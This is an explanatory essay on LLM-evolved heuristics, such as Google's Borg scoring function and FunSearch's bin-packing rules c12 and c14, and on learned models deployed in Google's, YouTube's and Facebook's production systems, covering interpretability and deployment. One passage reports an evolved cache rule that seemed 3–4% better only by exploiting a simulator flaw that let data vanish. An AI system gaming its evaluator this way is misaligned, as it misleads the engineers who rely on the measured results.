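Google DeepMind argued for AlphaZero on the grounds that a hand-written rule has to serve every workload, while a learning system can automatically create a separate rule for each kind of workload. The function Google deployed is, like a hand-written rule, a single formula for the whole fleet. If it did beat a policy tailored to each workload, either the tailoring was worth little or the policy did it poorly, and a published comparison could have shown which.

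The operational reasons, at least, are easy to check against the printed code. An engineer can predict the function's ranking with a pocket calculator, and deploying it means adding a few lines to a program that already calls a function of this kind. It is also easier to debug. If jobs with tiny processor requests started piling up on the wrong machines, the y/x term would be an obvious place to look, and an engineer could cap it without changing anything else.

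### The rest of Borg's score

Even someone who understands the formula completely cannot predict where Borg will put a job. Novikov and colleagues write that Borg picks the machine with the highest score "among other objectives". They don't list the others, but Verma and colleagues named several in 2015:

- the user's own preferences;
- evicting as few jobs as possible, and the least important ones;
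- choosing machines that already have the job's program and data files;
- spreading a job's parts across different power supplies and other possible points of failure;
- mixing high-priority and low-priority work on a machine, so that the important jobs can expand when their load rises.

Some of these factors could easily outweigh good packing. A job typically took about 25 seconds to start, and installing its files took about 80% of that, so a machine that already has the files can be the better choice even if its free space has the wrong proportions. LAVA's lifetime predictions, described in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025), are another factor for virtual machines.

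How Borg combines these objectives matters as much as which ones it includes. In the table of four machines, the best and worst scores were only 1.5 apart. For a job that needs 4 GB of memory and just 0.05 of a core, a machine with 2 cores and 32 GB free scores −5.35, while one with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores about −20.2, a gap of almost 15. The order is sensible, since the job should go where memory is plentiful and cores are scarce. But if Borg added the objectives' scores together, packing would matter about ten times as much for this job as for the earlier one, and could outweigh all the other objectives. In 2015, 20% of Borg's lower-priority tasks asked for less than a tenth of a core, so such jobs are not rare.

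Borg may avoid this by rescaling the scores first, as Kubernetes does by requiring every plugin to use the same range, but Google has not published that part of the code. The published function is one term in a larger calculation, and the proofs about it describe Borg's choices only when the other terms are equal.

### The function's status and Google's other evolved rules

In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) still described the 0.7% recovery in the present tense. Google's more recent lists of AlphaEvolve's uses, in the May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues and the July 2026 product launch by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, omit the Borg function. Both lists concentrate on newer results, so the omission is weak evidence that Google has retired the function, but neither confirms that it is still running.

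AlphaEvolve's other well-documented production rule helps train Google's Gemini models. Processors multiply large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip and compiler. Engineers can test sizes to find the best one, but they have to repeat the tests for every new shape. A heuristic gives a size for any shape immediately. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved a tiling heuristic on half of them and tested it on the other half.

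The multiplication code ran 23% faster on average with the evolved heuristic than with the one experts had written, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Together, these figures imply that the code accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering work according to the white paper, or weeks according to the public announcement.

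As with Borg, the surrounding system limits the harm a bad choice can do, because the tile size affects only how the processor divides up the multiplication. The evaluator was better than Borg's because AlphaEvolve timed every candidate on the real chips rather than in a simulator. The tiling heuristic's speed is documented, but the white paper does not print the heuristic itself, so outsiders cannot judge how readable it is.

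The May 2026 update adds two storage results. Refined heuristics in the Spanner database reduced write amplification, the amount of data written to storage relative to the amount requested, by 20%. AlphaEvolve also provided ideas for compiler optimizations that made software take up nearly 9% less storage space. Engineers may have written those optimizations themselves from AlphaEvolve's ideas, rather than shipping an evolved rule.

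According to the update, AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies, in two days instead of months. The published results that match this description come from a simulator. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for the last-level cache, the largest of the small, fast memories that a processor checks before main memory. On recorded Google workloads, with the processor also fetching data in advance, the best evolved rule ran programs 8.2% faster than LRU, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier rule, a lead of 5.3 percentage points. On an older, much-studied set of benchmarks, the lead was only 0.9 points after 18 days of searching.

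A cache rule of this kind is built into the processor, so the code in the simulator is only a model of a circuit. Gupta and colleagues had to check by hand that the rules could work in hardware and stayed within the storage limit, because the language models did not always follow instructions to meet these requirements. They also penalized long programs to keep the rules understandable, but they still needed experiments to find out which parts of one rule mattered. When they switched its mechanisms on one at a time, they found that two accounted for most of the gain.

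One early candidate seemed to beat the best existing rule by 3–4%. It did so by letting some writes skip the cache, which the simulator did not support, so the data vanished and the simulated processor spent no time storing it. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulations run faster.

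## The FunSearch bin-packing rules and what reading them reveals

Borg has to fit jobs onto machines in two dimensions, cores and memory. FunSearch's designers worked on a simpler, one-dimensional version of this problem and published in full the rules they found. The researchers Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez later tried to explain how those rules work, a direct test of how much an expert can learn from evolved code.

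### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of given sizes into as few equal-capacity bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one permanently before seeing the next.

Suppose that bins hold 150 units and an item of size 40 arrives. Three bins in use have 55, 45 and 65 units free, in that order, and there are empty bins too. First Fit, Best Fit and Worst Fit each make a different choice:

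- First Fit takes the bin with 55 units free, because it comes first in the list.
- Best Fit takes the one with 45 free.
- Worst Fit takes the one with 65 free, the emptiest bin already in use.

These choices leave gaps of 15, 5 and 25 units. If every item is at least 20 units, only the gap of 25 is still usable.

### FunSearch's results

FunSearch evolved a single scoring function, starting from Best Fit. Its inputs are the item's size and a list of the free space in each bin. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for two kinds of data:

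- In the uniform data, bins hold 150 units and all whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 are equally likely. The search scored candidates on 20 sequences of 120 items, and the researchers chose the winner on 20 sequences of 250.
- In the Weibull data, bins hold 100 units and sizes follow a hump-shaped curve that averages about 40. The search used five sequences of 5,000 items.

The FunSearch researchers tested the winning rules on other sequences of items and compared the number of bins used with a lower bound that no packing can beat, even with every item known in advance. The table gives the excess over that bound as a percentage.

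| Test data | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

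The search was also reliable. Ten separate runs on the Weibull data all produced a rule that beat Best Fit.

Part of the gain comes from fitting each FunSearch rule to one known distribution of item sizes, whereas Best Fit treats every workload alike. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, revised June 2026), Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these two distributions, so FunSearch had no specialized hand-written rule to beat.

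Romera-Paredes and colleagues use bin packing as their example when they call code easier to deploy than a neural network, but they did not test a network on the task. They mention potential uses, such as job scheduling, but report no production use, so these rules are research results, unlike the Borg function.

### Rule c12

Herrmann and Pallez call the best rule for the uniform data c12, after its place in FunSearch's supplement. It is a chain of if-statements that depends only on how much space a bin would have left after taking the item:

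| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

For the 40-unit item, the bin with 45 units free scores 2, the one with 55 scores 0.97, and the one with 65 and an empty bin both score 0.99. c12 picks the bin with 45 free, as Best Fit does. Without that bin, Best Fit would pick the one with 55, while c12 would pick the one with 65, which ties with the empty bin for the highest score but comes earlier in the list.

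c12 never picks a bin that would have more than 7 but at most 21 units left, because such a bin scores at most 0.98 and there is always one that scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item, 100 units, would leave 50 units free in it.

So the different scores between 0.9 and 0.98 have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez point out that removing ten lines of the function would not change any choice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already tidied the published programs by removing unused lines and renaming variables. But these ten lines do run, so a reader would have to work through the argument above to notice that they are useless.

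The argument also depends on facts from outside the function, such as the bin capacity and the largest item size. If bins held only 100 units, an item of 85 would leave 15 units even in an empty bin, and c12 would have to leave a gap it otherwise avoids.

These gaps are worth avoiding because almost nothing fits in them. Suppose the only bin in use has 55 units free, and items of 40 and then 52 arrive. Best Fit puts the 40 in that bin, which wastes the remaining 15 units, and opens a new bin for the 52. c12 opens a new bin for the 40 and puts the 52 in the old one. Both rules have now used two bins, but Best Fit has 98 usable units left and c12 has 110.

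If the sequence had ended after the 40, c12 would have used one bin more than Best Fit. So the rule helps only when many items follow. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best Fit does better on average with fewer than 90 items. This explains why FunSearch's lead in the results grows from about half a percentage point at 120 items to almost 2.5 points at 1,000.

An expert can therefore use c12's code to explain its choices fully, and then use those choices to give a good explanation of its performance. FunSearch's designers gave much the same explanation, which is that Best Fit can leave gaps of 18 or 19 units that no item will ever fill.

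### Rule c14

The best rule for the Weibull data, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. Let *s* be the item's size, *b* the free space in a bin, and *m* the largest free space in any bin, which is 100 as long as there is an empty one. The function works in three steps:

1. It gives each bin the score (b − m)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. It makes the score negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly.
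3. From each bin's score, it subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list.

The first two steps are fairly clear. An exact fit has the only positive score, so the function chooses that bin. Otherwise the emptiest bin usually scores highest, because the formula's value mostly falls as free space grows and the second step reverses the order. If the function stopped there, it would open a new bin for nearly every item without an exact fit.

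The third step prevents this, but it makes a bin's score depend on its neighbor. Here is what happens to an item of size 30 when two bins in use have 45 and 80 units free and the next bin is empty:

| Free space, in list order | Scores after step 2 | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 80, 100 | −103.2, −20.7, −11.5 | −103.2, 82.5, 9.2 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 45, 100 | −20.7, −103.2, −11.5 | −20.7, −82.5, 91.7 | the empty bin |

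Both rows list the same bins, but in a different order. In the first row, the rule picks the bin with 80 free because it comes after a fuller one. In the second row, the empty bin comes after a fuller one, so the rule opens a new bin although both bins in use have room. The order of the list is irrelevant to the packing problem.

Herrmann and Pallez say that at the third step they could get no further by reading the code. They turned to experiments and describe only the successful ones. Since the formula favors nearly empty bins, they compared c14 with Worst Fit on 50,000 items, one item at a time. When both rules used a bin that already held something, they mostly chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not.

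They then looked at the bins Worst Fit had used on those occasions. Most would have had less than about 20 units left after taking the item. This gave them a description of c14 in three parts:

- If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
- Otherwise, use the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The threshold near 20 makes sense for this data, because only 8.4% of items are smaller than 20 and could fit in a smaller gap. But neither 20 nor 21 appears in the code. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the description is approximate. In the second row of the table, it predicts that the item will go in the bin with 80 units free, leaving 50, but c14 opens a new bin.

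### The rule from Evolution of Heuristics

A third rule falls between these two. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe each rule in plain language before writing its code, and they evolved the description and code together. In one prompt, they asked the model to find and remove redundant parts. They evolved their bin-packing rule on Weibull data like FunSearch's, with bins of 100 units.

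If *r* is the space left in a bin after packing, so that r = b − s, the score is

b / ((eʳ + 0.7) × eʳ) + (s/b) × √r + 0.3

with another 0.5 added if b is more than four times s. The code writes s/b in a longer way, as 1 − r/b. Unlike c14, the rule scores each bin without looking at its neighbors. Herrmann and Pallez still find it largely hard to explain, particularly the extra 0.5.

The exponential in the first term grows so fast that the term matters only when the item fits almost exactly. The second term is highest when r = s, which leaves room for another item of the same size. It has the same value at r and at s²/r. For example, an empty bin that would have 60 units left after taking an item of 40 scores about the same as a bin that would have 26.7 units left, since 40²/60 is about 26.7.

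So for an item of 40, a bin in use beats an empty one only if adding the item would leave at most 1 unit or at least 27. The rule avoids awkward gaps just as c12 does, but its upper threshold depends on the item. It is 13 units for an item of 30 and 37 for one of 45. For items larger than 50, a bin in use beats an empty one only if the item fits very tightly.

The extra 0.5 affects only items smaller than 25, because no bin has more than 100 units free. In the code that Herrmann and Pallez print, this line is labeled in a comment as a penalty for large bins, but it raises their scores. A reviewer who relied on the comment would get the rule backwards, and a search that scores only the packing does not select for accurate comments.

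FunSearch's supplement contains a similar case, a second rule for the uniform data that is shorter than c12 and performs slightly worse. The rule's main line is 1.56b − s − 4 ln b + 0.16, with a cap for large values. Calculating the scores for an item of 40 shows that the rule accepts gaps of up to 9 units or at least 22 and avoids those in between, though again these thresholds don't appear in the code.

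### Readable and interpretable

All these functions are readable, but it is less clear whether they are interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez use a test from a 2016 paper by Been Kim and colleagues, which asks whether people can work out a method's results in advance, accurately and without much effort.

"Results" here can mean the rule's choices (which bin it will pick) or its performance (whether it will use fewer bins than Best Fit). Herrmann and Pallez apply the test to performance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the gain by reading the code of c14 or the *Evolution of Heuristics* rule, while c12 was relatively easy to interpret.

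An operator may not need to meet this demanding standard, since a good evaluator already measures performance. For debugging, it matters more whether an engineer can predict the rule's choices. Calculating one choice by hand is little help, because anyone can also get a neural network's choice by running it. It is more useful to have a general statement that covers untried cases, such as "this rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units".

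c12 passes that version of the test, and the *Evolution of Heuristics* rule mostly passes if the reader is willing to do the algebra. c14 fails because even the description derived from experiments gets some of its choices wrong.

A rule's length is a poor guide to how easy it is to interpret. c12 is far easier to interpret than c14, even though c12 has more than 20 lines and c14 has only a handful. FunSearch favors short programs, but it still produced a rule as hard to interpret as c14.

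The original claim was also weaker than the one Herrmann and Pallez reject. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, explaining that they are easier to understand than "a list of numbers". The comparison is fair for their mathematical problems, where the alternative was a list of up to hundreds of thousands of vectors, but it does not show that an engineer could predict what a packing rule will do.

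### Two thresholds instead

Having seen the same pattern in all three rules, Herrmann and Pallez wrote it down directly, with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b* (here *b* is a threshold, not a bin's free space):

1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would have more than *b* units left, using First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
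3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On the uniform data, the best version used First Fit with a = 5 and b = 24. On average it needed 2.71% fewer bins than Best Fit and 0.71% fewer than c12. On the Weibull data, the best version used Worst Fit with a = 1 and b = 21. On average it needed 3.39% fewer bins than Best Fit and 0.12% fewer than c14.

The simple rule beats c14 by so little that the two are practically equal, and Herrmann and Pallez call their performance similar. This is enough to support their argument, because the simple rule ignores the order of the bins, which shows that good packing doesn't need c14's strange third step. Several other pairs of thresholds did about as well. All their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed about a million language-model samples.

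An engineer can also tell from the simple rule's description, without running it, when to use it. It suits long sequences in which few items are smaller than *b*. If all the items are small, it fills each bin only to about *b* units below capacity before opening another, so it can need up to c/(c − b) times the optimal number of bins, where *c* is the capacity. With the uniform settings, that is up to 19% more bins than optimal.

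Herrmann and Pallez's slides for an earlier talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), also show how to set the thresholds from the data. For uniformly distributed sizes, they suggest setting *a* to a third of the smallest size and *b* to one more than the smallest size. If the smallest size is 20, this gives 6.7 and 21, almost exactly the cutoffs of 7 and 21 hard-coded in c12. Nothing in c12 shows where these numbers come from, and Sim, Renau and Hart found in *Beyond the Hype* (2025) that it does poorly on other size distributions.

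### Code as a draft for experts

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who designed FunSearch, describe a process in which researchers examine a program, notice something interesting and use it to refine the search, rather than simply accepting the program. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their study seems to support this process. They also concede that knowing in advance that something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them.

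This is a large concession, because Best Fit had been the standard choice for decades and, according to Herrmann and Pallez, nobody had published a better rule for these distributions. They found their own rule after studying c12 and c14. They argue that knowing a better rule exists is not the same as insight, which is reasonable if the question is whether a language model made a mathematical discovery. An engineer who wants a good packing rule can be satisfied with either FunSearch's rules or theirs.

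Reading the code worked better in one of FunSearch's mathematical problems, finding large collections of vectors that satisfy certain constraints. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one program used each coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by 4, so it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. This suggested a symmetry. They checked that the symmetry was real, restricted the search to symmetric collections, and reached much larger cases.

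They had also used FunSearch to make that program easier to understand. They changed the score to penalize a program whenever it gave high priority to vectors that the surrounding code then had to reject. The new program was longer, but its structure was more obvious.

Experts have improved other FunSearch programs too. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), the programs construct inputs on which a known heuristic does badly. On one problem, the best earlier construction scored 2.0 and FunSearch's scored 3.05. Experts then modified FunSearch's construction and raised the score to 4.65.

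Language models can now do some of the expert's work. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran searches in which a language-model agent could run its own experiments before submitting a rule. On the benchmark of 120 uniform items, c12 uses 5.3% more bins than the lower bound. The agents' rules averaged 2.9% to 4.1% more, depending on the model. Without the experiments, the same system's rules used 5.1% to 5.6% more, about the same as c12.

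One agent measured where Best Fit wastes space and found that gaps of less than 20 units accounted for 58% of the waste. It then estimated that a bin with less than 20 units free would still have all of that space empty at the end, while a bin with more than 20 units free would have an expected waste of only about 7 to 11 units, however much space was free. The agent's rule puts each item where it reduces the expected waste most.

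This also explains c12's preferences. If the expected waste is 9 units for any bin with more than 20 units free, putting an item of 40 in a bin with 45 free lowers that bin's expected waste to 5. Putting it in a bin with 65 free leaves the expected waste at 9, and putting it in one with 55 free raises it to 15. c12 ranks the three bins in this same order, from best to worst.

The agent's code contains a table of 13 fitted numbers, each representing the waste to expect from a bin with a given amount of free space, so an engineer could check the table against production data. The table looks less readable than c12's if-statements, but an engineer would have nothing to check c12's 0.95 against.

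### Would a network's weights have done as well?

Herrmann and Pallez write that they analyzed c14 just as they would have had to analyze a complete black box. Their experiments used only the inputs and the chosen bins, and a neural network that chose bins would provide the same kind of data. Someone could have found a threshold near 20 by comparing the network's choices with Worst Fit's, without looking at its weights.

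But by their own account, the code was more useful than this. They thought of comparing c14 with Worst Fit because the formula favors nearly empty bins. The code also makes it obvious that the order of the bins matters, since one line subtracts each score from the next. A tester with a network would discover this only by thinking to shuffle the bins. Anyone could also have tested a network for the mathematical symmetry, but the researchers suspected it only because they saw it in the code.

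A network that replaced a rule as simple as c12 would be almost as easy to analyze. If it scored each bin using only the item's size and the bin's free space, it would have just 7,371 possible inputs in the uniform data, each a pair of whole numbers. An engineer could list every score and prove that the network never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. A network that received the whole list of bins, as c14 does, would have far too many possible inputs to list.

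As their last step, Herrmann and Pallez replaced c14 with a rule they had written themselves, rather than repairing it or simplifying its formula. They could have replaced a trained network in the same way, but they did not try their method on one, so nobody knows how much longer the method would have taken.

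## What it takes to run a learned model in production

A rule such as c12 goes into production as a few lines in a program that engineers already build, test and release. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing by itself. To use one, a host system also needs:

- code that computes the model's inputs, called features, in exactly the same way during training and in use;
- a way to manage versions of the model file, since engineers retrain the model on newer data;
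- a library that runs the model inside the host system, or a separate server that answers requests over a network;
- a latency budget, which is the longest the host system can wait for an answer;
- monitoring of the model's accuracy and its effects;
- a fallback.

Evolved code needs some of this too. Google's evolved scheduling function has to be fast, and "free memory" has to mean the same thing in Borg as it did in the simulator. A learned model clearly adds the model file, the library and the training data. Borg also runs a learned model, so we can see what these additions involve in the same scheduler.

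### Predicting how long a virtual machine will run

Ling and colleagues call the scheduling method that uses this model NILAS, for Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling. Its goal is to leave more physical machines, or hosts, completely empty. Google needs empty hosts for its largest virtual machines and for quick security updates, and it can switch spare ones to a low-power mode. A host becomes empty only when its last virtual machine exits, so it helps to group virtual machines that will finish at about the same time. Long-running virtual machines matter most because the 12% that run for an hour or more use 98% of the resources.

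A single estimate of a virtual machine's lifetime, made when it starts, is often misleading. Suppose that half the virtual machines of some type run for one day and half for seven. The average is four days, which is wrong for all of them, but any still running after two days must have five days left. The model therefore has to predict the whole distribution of lifetimes, so that the scheduler can calculate the expected remaining time from how long a virtual machine has already run.

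Google's model does this with 2,000 small decision trees whose outputs add up to one prediction. Its nine inputs include the virtual machine's size, location and running time so far. Each virtual machine in the historical data provides several training examples, at 12.5%, 25% and further fractions of its lifetime, and the model learns to predict the time remaining at each point. To update a prediction, Borg runs the model again with the new running time.

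Google required the model to be interpretable and explainable. The team started with a lookup table of survival curves, but it found only 38% of the virtual machines that would run for more than a week, and only 38% of its picks were correct. The trees found 70% and were right 99% of the time. A neural network was equally precise but found only 58%. Nobody could read 2,000 trees the way Herrmann and Pallez read c12, so "explainable" must mean something weaker here, such as being able to measure how much each input affects the predictions.

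The training data comes from database queries over past virtual machines, whereas Borg computes the same inputs live. Small differences between the two can make the model's predictions badly wrong. For example, the model takes running time as the base-10 logarithm of the number of hours, so 24 hours becomes 1.38. If Borg passed 24 instead, the input would mean 10²⁴ hours, and the model would still return a prediction rather than an error. In one early deployment, the team found that Borg was calling the model incorrectly.

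### How a rule uses the prediction

When a new virtual machine arrives, NILAS estimates when each suitable host would otherwise become empty, using updated predictions for everything already on it. It then calculates how much longer the new virtual machine would keep the host occupied:

extra time = max(exit time of the new virtual machine − exit time of the host, 0)

Finally, it converts the extra time into a penalty of 0 for less than 30 minutes, 1 for 30 to 60 minutes, 2 for 60 to 90 minutes, and so on, with wider bands for longer times. If the new virtual machine is expected to run for five hours, a host that will be occupied for six hours anyway gets a penalty of 0. A host that would have been empty in 3 hours and 50 minutes gets a penalty of 2, because it would stay occupied for another 70 minutes.

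The bands are necessary because Borg, when placing virtual machines, compares hosts on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. If the cost were an exact number of seconds, hosts would almost never tie, and the packing score, which comes next, would hardly ever matter. Only the order of the packing scores counts, so a function with widely spread scores, like Google's evolved one, could not outweigh the other objectives.

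Ling and colleagues call the method non-invasive because the lifetime cost ranks just above packing and below all the other business objectives. A wrong prediction can waste space but cannot override a higher-ranked objective.

Updating the predictions also limits how long an error lasts. If every virtual machine on a host had outlived its original prediction, then without updated predictions the scheduler would treat the host as about to become empty and keep long-running virtual machines off it, even if the host stayed occupied for days.

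### A server or the scheduler itself

The team first considered running the model on separate servers, as Microsoft researchers had done for a similar scheduler. But these servers would have run on Borg, so the scheduler would have depended on machines it was responsible for scheduling. As Worah and Maas explain, a failure in the model servers could then have spread to the scheduler. The team ruled out loading the model from a distributed file system for the same reason. Instead, they compiled it into the Borg program, which added less than 10 MB to the program's size.

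This also cut the median prediction time to 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than in the Microsoft system, where it works out to about 7 milliseconds. Updating the predictions for 100 virtual machines one after another therefore takes about 0.9 milliseconds instead of 0.7 seconds. Since each cluster gets between 10 and 100 scheduling requests per second, frequent updates are practical only at the faster speed.

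Even so, updates became a bottleneck in some very large zones, so the team added a cache of each host's predicted exit time. Borg recalculates that time when a virtual machine arrives on or leaves the host, or when the predicted time passes. Otherwise, it does so only at a set interval, such as once a minute.

Because the model is part of the Borg program, Google releases it like any other code change. A new version goes to a small part of the fleet first, and the tests cover the model and scheduler together. Ling and colleagues feared that a model with its own release process would bypass these checks and become a single point of failure. A new model has to wait for the next Borg release, but Google could release one every week and the model needs retraining only about once a month. Ling and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each group of hosts, but this worked no better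 and would have meant many more files to manage.

So a learned model can go through the same release process as code, and that part of "ease of deployment" doesn't depend on readability. Still, most of the effort on NILAS went into getting it to production. The project began in 2020 and soon had early versions running in simulation, but NILAS did not reach production until early 2024. The model's task was also easier than a learned policy's would be, because it only makes predictions, and an ordinary rule is used to make the decisions.

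### Production results and simulations

The main measure is the share of hosts that are empty. A gain of one percentage point, such as from 20% to 21%, makes 1% of the hosts available for other uses.

| Method | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Production: three pilots, each using half the hosts in a pool | 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 points more empty hosts |
| NILAS | Production: two pilots on whole pools | 4.9 and 6.1 points more |
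| NILAS | Production: whole fleet, for one family of virtual machines | 4 points more |
| NILAS | Simulation of 24 pools | 6.1 points more |
| LAVA | Simulation of the same pools | 6.5 points more |
| LARS | Simulation with perfect knowledge of lifetimes | 4.32% and 4.55% fewer moves between hosts |

In one of the whole-pool pilots, NILAS also reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 5.5% for processors. These figures can't be compared directly with the evolved function's 0.7%, which is a share of all Google's computing resources.

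LAVA (Lifetime-Aware VM Allocation) is meant to fix a weakness in NILAS. When a virtual machine runs longer than expected, NILAS extends the host's predicted exit time. It then places more long-running virtual machines there, and the host may never become empty. LAVA instead fills the gaps on a host with virtual machines that should finish at least ten times sooner than the host's longest-running ones, so even a fairly bad prediction is unlikely to keep the host occupied longer. In the simulation, LAVA improved on NILAS by only 0.4 points.

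With perfect predictions, NILAS would have gained 9.5 points in the simulation instead of 6.1, so it lost about a third of the possible gain to prediction errors.

When Borg needs to empty a host, LARS (Lifetime-Aware ReScheduling) decides the order in which to move its virtual machines. The one with the longest remaining time moves first. If each move takes 20 minutes, another virtual machine with 10 minutes left will finish before its turn and never need to move. LARS would probably avoid fewer moves with real predictions than with perfect knowledge of the remaining times.

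### YouTube's cache

Song and colleagues put HALP into production in YouTube's video cache in early 2022. When the cache needs room, LRU selects four candidates for eviction. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units then chooses which one to evict through a knockout tournament of three pairwise comparisons. As in Cold-RL, the shortlist limits the harm from a bad choice.

HALP avoids two of the usual burdens by training the network while the cache is running. Whenever the network compares two objects, the system saves the features it used. When a user next requests one of the two, that request shows which object was needed sooner, and the saved comparison becomes a training example. The network therefore trains on the same features it uses in production. HALP also has no model versions to release, because the network starts with random weights and updates them after every 1,024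 examples.

As a result, the weights in use have never been through a release test, although the code that trains them has, so monitoring matters more. YouTube kept its old hand-written rule on 1% of the machines and set an alert to go off if the machines with the network started to do worse.

The network was fast enough to run inside the cache software. A comparison took 720 nanoseconds, so choosing an object to evict took about 2.1 microseconds, compared with 60 microseconds for an earlier learned method that examined 64 objects each time. HALP used 1.8% more processor time than the old rule, but it reduced the amount of requested data missing from the cache at peak times by 9.1% on average, and videos started 1.22% sooner.

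These gains were difficult to measure because even machines running the same rule could differ by 10%. Song and colleagues therefore also compared machines on which nothing had changed, and used the differences to estimate the noise. In the raw data, 1.5% of racks seemed to do worse with HALP, but almost none did after they removed the noise. These results date from 2023 and compare HALP with YouTube's old rule, not with an evolved one.

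### Data-center cooling

In 2016, Google reported that machine-learning recommendations, which human operators reviewed and carried out, had reduced the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different settings, and the system applied the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety limits. Although the networks only made predictions, those predictions and the safety checks alone determined which settings were applied.

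Cooling needs stronger safeguards than scheduling. A scheduler can check that a job fits on a machine before placing it there, but a cooling controller can only predict how hot a room will be in an hour. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller for two large commercial sites. The controller could guarantee that its settings stayed within limits, but it could keep the resulting temperatures within limits only if its predictions were right.

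Google's controller discarded any settings whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and the local control system checked the rest again before applying them. If the controller broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old heuristics at any time. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which reduced the savings. Google had to maintain the old heuristics as a backup, as well as the networks.

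A separate server caused no latency problem here, because the controller had to act only once every five minutes. At the commercial sites, that gave it enough time to consider 100,000 combinations of settings before each action.

Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30% compared with the period before AI control. Luo and colleagues ran a better test, alternating the learned controller and the existing rules by day so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these tests as field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

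It is unclear whether Google still uses the 2018 system. Google's current page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives an efficiency figure for its data centers in 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says people in the industry still cite the 40% figure, and warns that such savings are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports criticism that the figure was not peer reviewed. It considers a 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centers better documented. That cut came from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the cooling system.

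Other companies have tried learned controllers since. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one, in use since 2021, that reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot region. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) saved 14–21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments in a production data center, without breaking any safety limits. But they also say that most data centers still use conventional controllers tuned by hand. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

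### Facebook's video player

Facebook trained a neural network to control video quality, but deployed a simple formula instead. A video player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and chooses a bitrate for each piece. If the bitrate is too high, the video stalls, and if it is too low, the picture is worse than it needs to be. Mao, Chen and colleagues trained a network to make this choice in a simulator, using more than 100,000 recordings of real viewing sessions (*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

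The player runs on the viewer's own device, because asking a server about every piece would add delay. The team also wanted a policy that engineers could understand and maintain. When they plotted the network's choices, the boundaries between bitrates were close to straight lines. They therefore calculated the network's average choice for many combinations of predicted bandwidth and buffered video, and fitted a formula with three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

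target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffered video + c

The player chooses the highest available bitrate below the target. The viewer's device doesn't run a neural network, so it needs no library to run one, and the new "model file" is three numbers.

In a week-long test on more than 30 million sessions, the formula raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with Facebook's existing hand-written rule. On slow connections, it raised the bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%. These results are evidence for a readable rule derived from a network, but they don't show whether Facebook kept using the formula after the test.

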